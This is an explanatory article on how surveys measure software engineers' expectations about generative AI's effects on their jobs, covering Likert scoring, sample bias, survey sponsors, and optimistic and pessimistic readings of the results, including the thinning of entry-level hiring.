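# What software engineers expect generative AI to do to their jobs, and how those expectations are measured

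## What the surveys ask and how the answers are scored

Generative AI is software that produces new content, such as text, images or computer code, in response to a written request. It became widely used after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and programmers were among the early users. Assistants such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code now write, explain and repair code. In *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026*, Greif (2026) reported that the web developers in his yearly survey now produce 54% of their code with AI tools, up from 28% a year earlier. Because these tools do part of engineers' work, researchers and companies now ask engineers what they expect to happen to their jobs.

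In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) asked 204 practitioners in 38 countries one of the fuller sets of questions about how generative AI affects their jobs. Only four of nineteen other questionnaire studies they tabulated dealt even partly with effects on roles, the job market, skills, pay or social contact at work.

### Five beliefs behind one word

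The word "replacement", often used in discussions of these surveys, covers at least five different expectations. Giray and colleagues wrote a separate statement for each. Every statement in the table below ended with "within the next five years". "GenAI" means generative AI, and "SE" means software engineering.

| Belief | What the person expects | Wording used by Giray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
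| Replacement expectation | Generative AI will take over the person's own role | "GenAI will replace my current role" |
| Role redefinition | The role will survive, with different tasks | "GenAI will redefine my current role rather than replace" |
| Job-market contraction | There will be fewer software jobs overall, whatever happens to the person's own | "GenAI will decrease the number of available SE-related jobs" |
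| Skill obsolescence | Most of the person's present skills will lose their use or market value | "GenAI will make the majority of my current skills obsolete" |
| Lower pay | Pay and benefits will fall | "GenAI will result in decreased compensation and benefits" |

The statements on role and skills contain the word "my", while the one on jobs concerns the whole profession. The one on pay doesn't specify whose pay, so one respondent may think of her own salary and another of the going rate.

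A person can hold any one of these beliefs without the other four. Suppose Ana maintains the payroll system of an insurance company. She may expect an AI system to take over her post by 2030 but think that other firms will hire as many engineers as ever, for the same kind of work, with the same skills and at the same pay. She then expects only replacement, and she plans to change employers. Or she may expect to keep her post but spend her days specifying and checking code that a machine drafts. This is redefinition, and it can leave most of her knowledge in use and her salary and the number of jobs unchanged. She may also expect only contraction, believing that her own job and tasks will stay the same but that firms will stop filling posts when people retire. Pay need not fall in that case if fewer young people train as engineers over the same years.

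Pay can fall without any of the other four changes if AI tools let more people compete for the same jobs, so that employers can offer a tenth less for the same work. Skill obsolescence is the hardest of the five to expect on its own, because a person whose skills are no longer useful will normally see her tasks change or lose her job. But skills can lose their market value while one employer still needs them. If the insurance company bans AI tools from its payroll system, Ana will keep writing code by hand on the same pay scale, even though no other firm would hire her to do it. The other firms will employ as many engineers as before, but with different skills.

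Only replacement and redefinition exclude each other, since a job cannot both disappear and survive in a changed form. A respondent can also reject both and expect no change. Respondents presumably hold several of these beliefs at once, and someone who expects her own role to disappear probably isn't optimistic about the job market. But her answer to one statement doesn't determine her answer to another, so a percentage for "fear of replacement" means little unless the reader knows which statement respondents saw.

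### How a Likert item works

All seven of Giray and colleagues' statements about the future were Likert items. (The two outside the table concerned social contact at work and the respondent's confidence in learning new skills.) A Likert item, named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, is a statement that respondents can agree or disagree with by picking one option on an ordered scale. The scale usually has five options: strongly disagree, disagree, neither agree nor disagree, agree, and strongly agree.

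The statement about replacement has a five-year horizon. Giray and colleagues kept their questionnaire open from May to November 2025, so the five years end between May and November 2030. An engineer who expects to lose her role to AI in 2035 should therefore disagree with the statement. Greif's yearly survey, by contrast, includes the statement "AI tools are a threat to my job security", which has no horizon, so there is no date on which an answer could be judged right or wrong.

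A person may choose the middle step because she thinks the odds are even, because she has no opinion, or because she would rather not say. Some survey designers separate these cases. Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, offered both "neutral" and "not sure" when it asked respondents about their attitude to AI tools; 15% chose neutral and 1% chose not sure. Other designers use scales that have no opposite poles. In DORA's *Survey Questions* (2025), from a Google research programme that studies software teams, some scales run from "not at all" through "moderately" to "extremely", so the middle step means a moderate amount rather than neutrality.

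Likert items are usually scored by agreement share, which is the number of people who chose "agree" or "strongly agree" divided by the number who answered. For example, in Devographics' *State of Devs 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,463 developers, respondents judged how likely it was that they would have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. The question does not mention AI, and its scale measures likelihood instead of agreement, but the answers are scored in the same way.

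| Step | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very unlikely | 1,243 | 23% |
| 2. Somewhat unlikely | 1,422 | 27% |
| 3. Equally likely/unlikely | 1,273 | 24% |
| 4. Somewhat likely | 956 | 18% |
| 5. Very likely | 440 | 8% |

Of the 5,334 people who answered, 1,396 (26%) chose one of the two upper steps. Devographics also published an average of 2.6, which treats the step numbers as quantities, and a median of 3, the step chosen by the middle person when respondents are ordered by their answers. The share suggests a worried minority, while the median suggests that the typical developer sees even odds. The median would have been 2 if three people had chosen step 2 instead of step 3.

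### An order without distances

The numbers 1 to 5 put the answers in order from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but the gaps between them may not be equal. Moving from "disagree" to "neither" may take a larger change of mind than moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". Averaging the scores treats the gaps as equal, and this assumption can determine which of two groups appears more worried.

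The same answers can rank two teams differently depending on how the steps of the scale are numbered. For example, on one hypothetical team of ten engineers, everyone answers "neither" to the statement that AI will replace them. On another team of ten, six disagree and four strongly agree. If the steps are numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the first team averages 3.0 and the second 3.2, so the second looks more worried. If the gap between "disagree" and "neither" is really twice as wide as the others, and the steps are numbered 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 to reflect that, the first team averages 4.0 and the second 3.6, so the first looks more worried.

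The agreement share counts the people who chose the upper steps of the scale, so it doesn't require any assumption about the distances between steps. It is easy to understand and compare, which is a good reason for its popularity, but it loses information about which step each person chose.

Combining the "likely" answers into a single percentage hides how strongly people hold a belief. In the Devographics data, 26% of respondents thought a forced change of career likely, but more than two thirds of them chose "somewhat likely". The overview that accompanies the results describes the whole 26% as people who "anticipated" a change of career, which is stronger than "somewhat likely". A single percentage also hides the difference between people who think an outcome unlikely and people who are neutral. In the same data, 50% thought a forced change unlikely and 24% were in the middle, but a reader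 who sees only the 26% figure may conclude that the other 74% thought it unlikely. Similarly, Stack Overflow's 2026 results include the headline that 62% like using AI. Of the other 38%, only 22% hold an unfavourable view.

The agreement share also misses changes of opinion among engineers who don't agree. If every engineer who strongly disagreed one year chose "neither" the next, opinion would have shifted considerably, but the agreement share would stay the same. For these reasons, the full distribution is more useful than any single figure drawn from it, and a careful report gives the share for each of the five responses.

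### Three other formats

Some surveys use a plain question with the answers yes, no and not sure. Stack Overflow (2025) asked, "Do you believe AI is a threat to your current job?" Of the roughly 36,000 people who answered, 15% said yes, 64% said no and 21% said "I'm not sure". The format is quick and lets people say they are unsure, but it doesn't record how strongly they hold their view. The score also depends on how the analyst treats the unsure answers, since leaving them out raises the yes share from 15% to 19%. A yes doesn't necessarily mean that someone expects to be replaced, because a person can see AI as a threat to their job and still expect to keep it.

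Other surveys give people a list of worries to choose from. Greif asked web developers, "Which of these general AI risks and issues are you most concerned about?", and job loss came top of a list that also included military use and environmental damage. Such results rank concerns but do not show how likely people think job loss is, since people may worry a lot about a small chance. An empty box may mean no concern or just less concern than about the other items. Where respondents can tick several boxes, the percentages add up to far more than 100. When Devographics asked developers which workplace problems they had already met in their careers, they ticked about four each, and 48% ticked job insecurity.

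The probability question is the format closest to a forecast. Researchers ask for a number, as in "What is the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that you will lose your current job within the next twelve months?" The differences between answers are meaningful, and a 40% chance is twice a 20% chance. Researchers can also check the answers against what happened. Calibration is the match between the stated chances and how often the events occur. If the answers are well calibrated, about one in five of the people who answered 20% will have lost their job a year later.

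The share of engineers who agree that AI will replace them cannot substitute for their estimates of how likely that is. If 100 engineers each put the chance of losing their role to AI at 30%, all of them might sensibly disagree with a Likert item saying that AI will replace them. The agreement share would then be zero, even though their estimates together imply that about 30 of them will lose their roles.

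### Who runs the surveys

The surveys named here, whatever their format, all use non-probability samples. The organisers reached people through contacts, or people volunteered, so nobody knows how likely a given engineer was to be included. Researchers can calculate how far a result may be from the truth about the whole profession only if they use a probability sample, in which people are drawn at random with known chances. Recruiting more volunteers doesn't make that calculation possible.

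Academic researchers in software engineering use the smallest samples and usually describe their methods most explicitly. Giray and colleagues piloted their questionnaire with five professionals, had a social scientist who specialises in surveys check it, and published the wording of every item. They found respondents through email, LinkedIn and personal networks, and sent the questionnaire to at most two people in any one organisation. They have an interest in publishing something new, and perhaps in showing that the subject needs more attention, since they conclude that companies and even governments should adopt generative AI more systematically.

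Stack Overflow has surveyed developers every year since 2011 and collected 30,903 responses in 2026. It recruits respondents mainly through its own site, blog, emails and social media accounts (Stack Overflow, 2025), so frequent visitors are more likely to see the invitation, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out. The company's *Developer Survey Results* (2017) said the survey was meant to inform developers and educate employers. The company also stands to both gain and lose business from AI. Its announcement, *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), appears beside advertisements for its AI product for businesses, its data licensing and its advertising service. The same page includes a complaint that chatbots and AI search summaries no longer send readers to the site.

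Developer-community surveys come from regular survey organisers such as Devographics, which publishes State of JavaScript, State of Devs and others. Greif, its best-known organiser, told a conference audience in *The State of AI for Web Development* (2026) that he was not an AI expert and that his only qualification was running online surveys. He has no AI model to sell, but he does need respondents and readers, and a striking topic attracts both. In a summary reprinted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026), the organisers acknowledged that developers who already use and care about AI are probably more likely to fill in a survey about it.

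Finally, vendors survey people they hope to sell to or whose labour they sell. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, balanced the answers of 24,534 developers in its *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) by geography, employment, programming language and use of its own products, but cautioned that its customers may still have been more likely to respond. BairesDev, which supplies outsourced developers, included leaner teams and new career paths among the expectations in its *Dev Barometer 2025 White Paper* (2025). It may benefit if clients come to think they need fewer developers of their own. The Linux Foundation, which publishes the *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* (2026), also sells training.

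A commercial interest is more likely to affect which statements respondents see and which results reach the headline than to make the answers false. GitLab, which sells a software development platform with AI features, reports in *The Intelligent Software Development Era* that 87% of respondents believe engineers who adopt AI are "future-proofing their careers". The statement is about job security, but anyone who agrees with it also has a reason to buy a product like GitLab's.

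## The view that the work will change and the jobs will remain

Few software engineers who expect to keep their jobs expect the work to stay the same. The majority view is that AI tools will take over much of the coding, while engineers decide what to build, assign the work and take responsibility for the result.

The largest set of answers about whether jobs will survive comes from the question "Do you believe AI is a threat to your current job?" Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) was the first to include it, and the company's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) included it again with the same wording.

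| Answer | 2024, all | 2024, professionals | 2024, learning to code | 2025, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 68.3% | 69.6% | 57.9% | 63.6% |
| Not sure | 19.6% | 18.7% | 27.1% | 21.3% |
| Yes | 12.1% | 11.7% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Number of answers | 36,328 | 28,142 | 4,068 | 36,000 |

Confidence fell between the two years, from 5.6 people answering no for every one who answered yes in 2024 to 4.2 in 2025. A larger share of learners among respondents is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Stack Overflow's *Developers want more, more, more* (2024) reported that people learning to code were less sure than professionals, but learners would have had to make up about half of the 2025 respondents to bring the share answering no down to 63.6% by themselves, and only 9% of respondents that year were students. Other changes in who volunteered may still account for some of the fall.

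A later article, Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), reports that the share of learners who see a threat stayed at 15% over the two years while their uncertainty fell. Its 2025 figures for learners are identical to those for all respondents, so the comparison is probably a mistake.

Stack Overflow published the results of its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) on 6 October. The overview's sections on work and AI cover job satisfaction, self-employment, attitudes to AI and trust in its output, but give no figure for whether developers see AI as a threat to their jobs. Cawley (2026), in *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, reported growing distrust about how AI may affect developers' jobs. Our World in Data notes that the survey no longer asked who was a developer by profession, so a 2026 percentage for professionals would be hard to compare with earlier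 ones.

Giray and colleagues found a similar split in 2025, with 62% disagreeing that generative AI would replace their role within five years and 21% agreeing.

### Smaller surveys from 2023 to 2025

The same confidence appears in academic surveys that predate the Stack Overflow question. *Study of software developers' experience using the Github Copilot Tool* (2023) reports a survey of developers, only 14.3% of whom had used the assistant. Most expected it to harm the employment of juniors but thought more experienced people were secure. Juniors were the largest group of respondents (42.9%) and seniors the smallest (21.4%), so seniors' confidence in their own jobs does not fully explain the result. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 42, in which each person accounts for more than two percentage points.

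Kuhail and colleagues surveyed 99 programmers about ChatGPT and similar tools. Most saw no immediate threat to their job security, but about half were concerned about later effects, particularly at entry level, according to the summary in *At What Cost?* (2026). *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) describes what is evidently the same survey and adds that programmers who trusted AI code generators more were also more afraid of replacement. This suggests that part of the majority's confidence rests on a low opinion of the tools. In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, 70% of professionals said AI was no threat to their job, and 45% rated AI tools bad or very poor at complex tasks. Confidence based on the tools' weaknesses should decline as the tools improve.

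Vaillant and colleagues surveyed 207 developers in 31 countries for *Developers' Perceptions on the Impact of ChatGPT in Software Development* (2024). Most believed that ChatGPT could not replace them entirely, though some feared layoffs. According to a summary in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), 73% thought ChatGPT made them more productive, but participants rated it poorly for critical tasks such as fixing bugs. Many wrote that it was their less experienced colleagues who were in danger, but the survey found no detectable link between participants' experience and their beliefs about layoffs.

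*At What Cost?* also summarises a 2024 questionnaire in Brazil that focused on job security. Respondents mentioned technical limitations and difficulty communicating with AI systems.

Bonin, Smolinski and Winiarski (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Software Development*, collected 96 questionnaires in Poland and kept the 68 from people who worked in software development. They published no agreement shares for this pilot, so it can't show how many people feel safe, but it gives some idea of who feels less safe. Job insecurity was higher among respondents whose employers gave AI investment a higher priority. The correlation was 0.549, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The link with how far the employer had already adopted AI was weaker, at 0.403. (The abstract attaches the higher number to adoption, but the table of results assigns it to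 strategy.)

The same people rated both their employer's investment in AI and their own job insecurity, so the link may arise because worried people notice more AI around them. If the link is real, though, some developers who see no threat may work for companies that have not yet invested much.

### Why developers expect their jobs to last

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Use AI for Everything*, asked 19 practitioners for their reasons in interviews between April and August 2024. The interviewees worked in China, Singapore, Australia, the United States and Europe, and all had used AI tools, as the study required. Seventeen saw AI as an assistant, and four acknowledged that it might replace some of their work. Five said that developers should embrace AI rather than worry about it, which is a sensible attitude but includes no estimate of how large the risk is.

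The others' reasons date from a time when "AI tools" mostly meant ChatGPT, which all 19 mentioned. Many developers have since moved to coding agents, so the reasons need checking against what these programs do. An agent works through a task in many steps, reading the existing code, changing files, running tests and trying again after a failure. Stack Overflow found that 31% of respondents used agents in its 2025 survey and 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026.

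The most common reason by far, given by twelve interviewees, was that "AI is just a tool." One of them compared AI to a full-featured programming environment, which makes a programmer faster than a basic text editor does but leaves the programming to her. The comparison fits agents badly, because they do work that no editor does. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) described using agents to draft and validate requirements documents, implement whole features, debug code and analyse storage logs.

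The remaining argument for this view is that experienced people still supervise agents closely. Huang (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. These developers valued agents for productivity but kept control of design and implementation because they cared about software quality. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, participants who worked on large companies' live products usually delegated only small tasks that an agent could finish in about a minute or less. Stack Overflow found in 2026 that 67% of people who develop with AI use it to generate code in familiar areas, while only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. These findings show how people choose to use agents, but not whether agents could do more, and a company under pressure to cut costs may choose differently.

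Seven interviewees argued that software work is more than coding. The argument has two versions, and the first lists things that AI can't help with. One interviewee named dependency management (keeping track of the outside components a program relies on), security, infrastructure and the automated pipeline that tests and releases code. Such lists go out of date. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that agents now review routine dependency updates, with people overseeing only a small part of the work.

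The other version concerns knowledge of the business. One interviewee said that local banks in Europe may each have their own processes, and that somebody has to know them. This argument has held up better. Even *The End of Code Review*, which argues that agents can take over most inspection of code, leaves humans to review changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has access to. A bank can provide that access by writing its processes down, but somebody must write the description and notice when it is wrong, which is a large part of what developers mean by a changed role.

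The argument is stronger for an individual engineer's job than for the size of her team. If an engineer spends 14 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and an agent reduces this to 2 hours of instructions and 5 hours of checking, she saves 7 hours. Nobody could eliminate her job for that reason, because 33 hours of her work remain. But a team of six such engineers now has 198 hours of work a week, which five people could do in 40 hours each. The employer can give the six more to build or choose not to replace the next one who leaves. Even if the team shrinks this way, all six could truthfully have answered in a survey that AI was no threat to their current job.

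**Humans have the final say.** Only three interviewees gave this reason, but it may be the strongest. One said that AI might answer 9.5 out of 10 questions well and be very far off on the rest, so only a human could give the final guarantee. At that rate, a team that accepts 20 changes a day from an agent lets in one bad change a day, on average, unless somebody catches it. Reading all 20 is worthwhile because nobody knows beforehand which one is bad. If the agent made one mistake in a thousand changes, the team would read for ten weeks to find one, and might sensibly read only the changes that could do serious damage.

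In code review, an engineer reads a colleague's change before it joins the shared code. *The End of Code Review* argues that agents can now meet every stated goal of this practice faster than people can, and that human oversight will narrow to lasting decisions about architecture, security-critical parts of regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. Developers are more cautious. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, and under 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

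Part of this reason doesn't depend on how often agents make errors. When a payroll run goes wrong, the company, its auditors and its employees want a person who can explain and correct it. However, one person can answer for the work of many agents.

Four interviewees expected new roles to appear, and Pan and colleagues give the example of the prompt engineer, a specialist in writing instructions for AI. Some recent evidence points towards fewer separate roles. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), people who build software agents described specialisms merging, with one person responsible for a piece of work from start to finish. "Now everyone is basically a full-stack engineer," one said, meaning someone who handles both the part of a program that users see and the servers behind it. He added that colleagues sometimes no longer needed to collaborate. Product managers, who decide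 what a product should do, had begun to build their own demonstrations before writing requirements.

New work may also appear outside existing companies. The share of Stack Overflow respondents who described their organisation as "just me" rose from 3.9% in 2025 to 10.5% in 2026. In announcing the results, Stack Overflow links the rise to people running their own businesses with the help of AI agents, but also suggests that some people may be working for themselves because nobody will hire them. The survey can't separate the two explanations.

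Programmers have automated parts of their own work since the 1950s, when compilers began to translate readable code into machine instructions, and the profession grew for decades afterwards. One of Pan and colleagues' interviewees applied this pattern to AI, arguing that a new tool may eliminate some jobs but also creates opportunities, even if AI one day does everything that software engineers do now. This argument is about the total number of jobs, not whether each person keeps theirs, and it depends on AI resembling the earlier tools. A compiler took over one step and left programmers the steps before and after it, whereas an agent can take over several steps in a row. History is a good reason to doubt that demand for software will run out, but a weaker reason to think that people will do the same share of the work.

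### What a changed role consists of

When respondents expect their role to be "redefined", they mostly have in mind specifying what the software should do, delegating the work to an agent, and reviewing the result. Suppose the tax office changes a threshold. Ana, the payroll engineer from the earlier example, would formerly have found the rule in the code, edited it and written tests. Now she gives an agent a description of the change, including how to round the amounts and which employees stay on the old threshold until the end of the year. She then reads the changes it proposes and runs last month's payroll under both versions to see whose pay differs. If she forgets to mention the employees on the old threshold, the agent may produce tidy code that pays them the wrong amount.

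Handing work to a coding agent and checking its output both take skill. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), researchers interviewed people who use coding agents, then observed a 40-minute coding session. They asked, among other things, how large a piece of work people usually hand over and how they check the output. Handing over a larger piece takes fewer instructions but leaves more to check at once, and early mistakes may affect everything after them. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, described the change as one in which "every individual becomes almost a manager of agents", in an interview that Stack Overflow quotes beside its 2026 results.

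In 2024, Stack Overflow asked developers how they expected their workflow to differ in a year because of AI, and 15,136 people wrote an answer. The company grouped the answers by recurring phrases and concluded that developers most often expected changes in the time they spent on tasks and in how complex those tasks were. The largest group, labelled "Seamless Time", contained 503 answers, about 3% of the total, so no single expectation dominated.

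Most surveyed developers expect change. In Giray and colleagues' survey, 79% expected the role to be redefined, and the World Economic Forum's *Software developers are the vanguard of how AI is redefining work* (2026) reports that close to seven in ten developers expected their role to change further in 2026. The second figure comes from BairesDev, which sells developers' services. The article presents such results as evidence that AI is expanding skilled roles, but they would also include any developers who expect to be demoted or to spend their days correcting AI output. The same article reports that only four in ten developers said AI had already expanded their career opportunities.

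Jobs can also remain but become less pleasant. The share of Stack Overflow survey respondents who said they were not happy at work rose from 28% in 2025 to 33% in 2026. The company attributes the increase to innovation and uncertainty in general, and the figures don't isolate the effect of AI.

Employers offer some support for developers' confidence. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, based on a survey of employers, lists software developers among the fastest-growing jobs to 2030. In its 2026 report on technical staff, the Linux Foundation, which sells training, says that "the narrative around AI and jobs continues to miss the point". Employers know their hiring plans better than their staff do, so the Forum's survey is a useful check on developers' optimism. But it came out in January 2025, before agents were in common use, and employers can easily revise plans to hire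 more developers by 2030.

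## The view that jobs will be fewer, harder to enter and worse paid

More recent evidence about employers' plans is less encouraging for developers. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review by the Stanford University institute HAI, one third of organisations expect AI to reduce their workforce in the coming year, while almost half expect little or no change. Organisations anticipate the most reductions in software engineering, service operations and supply chain. The share of organisations expecting cuts doesn't show how many jobs would be lost. If a third of equally large employers each cut 5% of their staff and the others cut nobody, total employment would fall by less than 2%.

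The pessimistic view of software work assumes that AI tools let each engineer finish more work, and that employers use the gain to hire fewer people and ask more of those they employ. Beginners then find fewer openings, people with jobs do more for the same salary, and more applicants compete for each vacancy, which makes it harder to ask for a raise. All this could happen without AI completely replacing any engineer. In Giray and colleagues' survey, 21% of respondents expected AI to take over their role, but 54% expected fewer software jobs and 31% expected lower pay.

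Whether the second assumption holds depends largely on how much more software customers want. The number of jobs is the total amount of work divided by the work each engineer does. If each engineer gets 50% more done and customers want 20% more software, the number of jobs falls by a fifth (1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8). If customers want 50% more, the number of jobs stays the same. Optimists expect demand to keep up, as it did after earlier tools, while pessimists point to how fast output per engineer is rising.

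### What web developers report

Greif's State of Web Dev AI survey, which 7,258 web developers answered in 2026, gives an idea of that speed. The average share of code that respondents produced with AI nearly doubled in a year. Greif told a conference audience that most people generated perhaps 20% or 25% of their code with AI in 2025, and that many more now generate 80% or 90%. Respondents who produce nearly all their code with AI went from the second smallest group to the largest. The share who use AI "constantly" to write or rework code rose from 11% to 21%.

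These are people's own estimates, and they are hard to make. In *54% AI-Generated and Climbing*, a podcast episode about the survey, Bos and Tolinski (2026) tried to answer the question themselves. Bos didn't know how to put a number on his own share and guessed about 70%. Tolinski put his at nearly 90%, but only by volume, because AI writes far more code than a task needs. If half of the AI's lines in the survey's 54% average were unnecessary, AI would have produced only 27 of every 73 useful lines, or 37%. The increase is probably real, but the share of code a developer produces with AI is not the share of her work that AI does.

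Greif concludes that developers are well aware that AI may threaten their jobs, and he mentions recent layoffs at Meta. Respondents chose job loss more often than any other item on his list of general AI risks. Military use came second with 45%, so more than 45% must have chosen job loss.

Greif also relays a commenter's argument for pessimism, that you can lose your job even if AI can't do it, because your boss thinks it can. Many of the reasons developers give for feeling safe are weaknesses in the tools, such as errors in unusual cases. These weaknesses protect an engineer only if her manager knows about them and gives them the same weight she does. An employer who is wrong may have to hire again, but the engineer will already have lost her job.

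Tolinski said that Sentry, the software company he works for, uses AI heavily but is still hiring and has made no layoffs. He thinks companies that hired sensibly before still do. One employee's account of one company can't show how common this is.

### More work for the same pay

Technology workers in one survey worried more about workload, pace and the quality of their work than about losing their jobs to AI. For *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) surveyed readers of a newsletter about product management and careers. Asked what worried them about AI and their career, 51% chose having to do more for the same pay, 46% an unsustainable pace, 41% a decline in the quality of their work and 22% losing their job to AI. The respondents include product managers, designers, researchers and founders, so the results describe engineers only as part of a wider group.

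Engineers who keep their jobs may still have to do more work for the same salary. Suppose Ana, the payroll engineer, used to finish ten changes a month in 40-hour weeks, and her manager now expects fifteen because she has an AI agent. If the agent makes her 50% faster, she can meet the target in the same hours, and her employer gets the whole gain. If it makes her only 25% faster, she needs to work 48 hours a week. Her salary stays the same, so her hourly pay falls by a sixth.

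Surveys can easily miss this change unless they include a question about workload. Ana would be right to say that AI has not threatened her job and to disagree that it has reduced her compensation. The heavier workload can still reduce the number of jobs, because an employer that gets fifteen changes from each engineer needs two people for work that used to take three.

In *Technostress in the Age of AI*, a study by de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), one developer wrote that "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster" and so give out more work with less time to do it. Another had to take over data science work after layoffs that the respondent attributed to AI. *At What Cost?* cites research on earlier technologies which found that employers tend to raise their standards when tools make people more productive. It also reports that organisations adopting generative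 AI have begun to expect more output while cutting staff and entry-level roles, but it is a position paper and offers no new data on how many have done so.

Segal and Rachitsky also write that pay in the technology industry has risen. Engineers can still be squeezed, since a salary can rise by 5% while the expected output rises by 50%. But for now, "worse paid" is more accurate about pay relative to work than about salaries.

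The same survey asked respondents how worried they were about being laid off in the next year. It found that 41.2% were at least moderately worried, including 19.9% who were very or extremely worried, while 28% were not worried at all. Half of respondents also thought AI was replacing parts of their job at least moderately. Segal and Rachitsky compared the answers to the two questions and found a correlation of 0.05, so worry about layoffs was almost unrelated to how much of their job respondents thought AI was replacing.

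Segal and Rachitsky conclude that people fear layoffs but mostly don't blame AI for them. In their data, worry was highest at companies with more than 10,000 employees. In the 2026 survey by Devographics, nearly one in ten developers had been laid off in the previous nine months, whatever the cause.

A correlation close to zero can also hide two opposite effects. One person may see AI "replacing parts of my job" as relief from a tedious task, and another may see it as a warning. Answers to another of Segal and Rachitsky's questions support this reading. Asked how AI had changed the way they saw themselves as professionals, 49% of respondents felt "amplified", 27% "redefined", 14% "destabilized" and 5% "diminished". Layoff worry rose steadily from the amplified group to the diminished group, so it may depend less on how much of the job AI has taken over than on whether the person feels stronger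 or weaker as a result.

It can also be unclear whether someone lost a job to AI or for another reason. If a company dismisses one of two engineers and gives the other an AI agent and both workloads, the dismissed engineer could describe her loss either way. The 22% and the 41.2% are therefore best read as answers to different questions, and the gap between them doesn't measure how many layoffs people expect AI to cause.

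The pace already seems to be burning people out. Among Segal and Rachitsky's respondents, the share who were at least moderately burned out rose from 44.7% in 2025 to 55.7% in 2026, and the share who were optimistic about their career fell from 54.8% to 48.7%. Different people may have volunteered in the two years, however. Devographics found that 62% of developers had experienced burnout at some point in their career, the same as the year before, but a lifetime figure changes slowly even when current burnout is rising.

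Devographics also reported that around two thirds of developers had recently felt less motivated. That figure excludes the 18% of respondents who skipped the question, which had no option for people with none of the listed problems. If everyone who skipped it had none of those problems, the share of all respondents would be 54%.

### Career worries in developers' own words

De Souza Santos and colleagues let developers describe their worries in their own words, which can reveal worries that a survey's designers wouldn't think to list. This was part of a study of technostress, the strain of using technology and having to adapt to it. By the beginning of August 2026 they had 121 usable responses from software professionals in 26 countries. They recruited 102 people through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants, 16 at a large South American software company and 3 through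 their own contacts. Most participants were developers or engineers, and 75 had five years' experience or less.

One open question asked how, if at all, the growth of AI had created "concerns, uncertainty, or pressure" about the respondent's future career in software development. Two researchers independently labelled each answer, settled their differences in meetings and grouped the labels into themes. An answer could count towards several themes.

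| What participants described | People | Share of 121 |
|---|---|---|
| Insecurity about whether software careers remain viable | 55 | 45% |
| Changing roles and responsibilities | 36 | 30% |
| Pressure to keep adapting and repositioning | 31 | 26% |
| AI as an opportunity rather than a threat | 29 | 24% |
| New demands from employers | 25 | 21% |
| Uncertainty about the value of their expertise | 24 | 20% |
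| Disruption of the routes into and up the profession | 21 | 17% |

The 55 people in the largest group wrote about falling demand for developers, layoffs and the difficulty of finding or keeping work. One described anxiety about "landing the next job because of the lack of positions". They raised these concerns without being given a statement to agree with.

The percentages count participants who mentioned each worry, not everyone who would agree with it, so they could overstate or understate how common each worry is. The question asks for concerns, which makes people more likely to think of some. But someone who wrote only about layoffs may also worry about juniors, so 17% is closer to a minimum for that theme among these participants. De Souza Santos and colleagues call the findings preliminary and are collecting more responses for a statistical analysis.

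The 36 people who wrote about changing roles predicted less routine coding and more architecture, technical decisions and supervision of AI, much as the optimists did, but they felt differently about it. One worried that the job would turn from solving problems into "just reviewing AI code all day".

### How the route from junior to senior could close

The most detailed pessimistic argument concerns people who are not yet in the profession. New engineers usually get small tasks, such as adding a field to a form or writing tests for an existing function. These tasks suit beginners because they are clearly described, which also makes them suitable for AI agents. Participants in the technostress study saw AI increasingly doing work that companies used to give to less experienced developers.

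Employers have less reason to hire beginners when an agent can do routine tasks. Suppose a senior engineer needs an hour to explain a small task and an hour to check the result, whether a beginner or an agent does it. If the agent returns the work in ten minutes and the beginner in two days, the beginner's main advantage is that she will be a better engineer next year. But she may have moved to a competitor by then, which gets a trained engineer without paying for the training. Beginners used to cover part of this cost by doing routine tasks while they learned. Without those tasks, each employer would rather hire people whom somebody else has trained.

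Some evidence is consistent with a decline in entry-level jobs. BairesDev found that 58% of developers expected smaller teams as automation reduces entry-level tasks. Its 2025 surveys reached more than 1,600 developers in 63 countries, according to the World Economic Forum. One participant in the technostress study said that companies were "not hiring as many juniors as they used to", and Stanford HAI reports that employment among developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since 2024.

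Beginners who do find a job may learn less in it. *At What Cost?* points out that juniors learn by programming alongside experienced colleagues, asking them questions and reviewing code with them. If they take their questions to an AI tool, they lose some of that contact, and they may not yet know enough to judge the tool's answers. Pressure to work faster makes this worse. One developer in the technostress study felt pressure to produce more because of AI and added, "I don't have enough time to learn new concepts in depth."

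The final step, a shortage of senior engineers, takes years to appear. Suppose an industry hires 1,000 beginners a year, and 600 of them are senior engineers six years later. If it cuts hiring to 600, the same rate gives it only 360 new seniors six years later. Until then the supply of seniors looks normal, so employers don't notice a problem. Once they do, hiring more beginners takes another six years to fix it.

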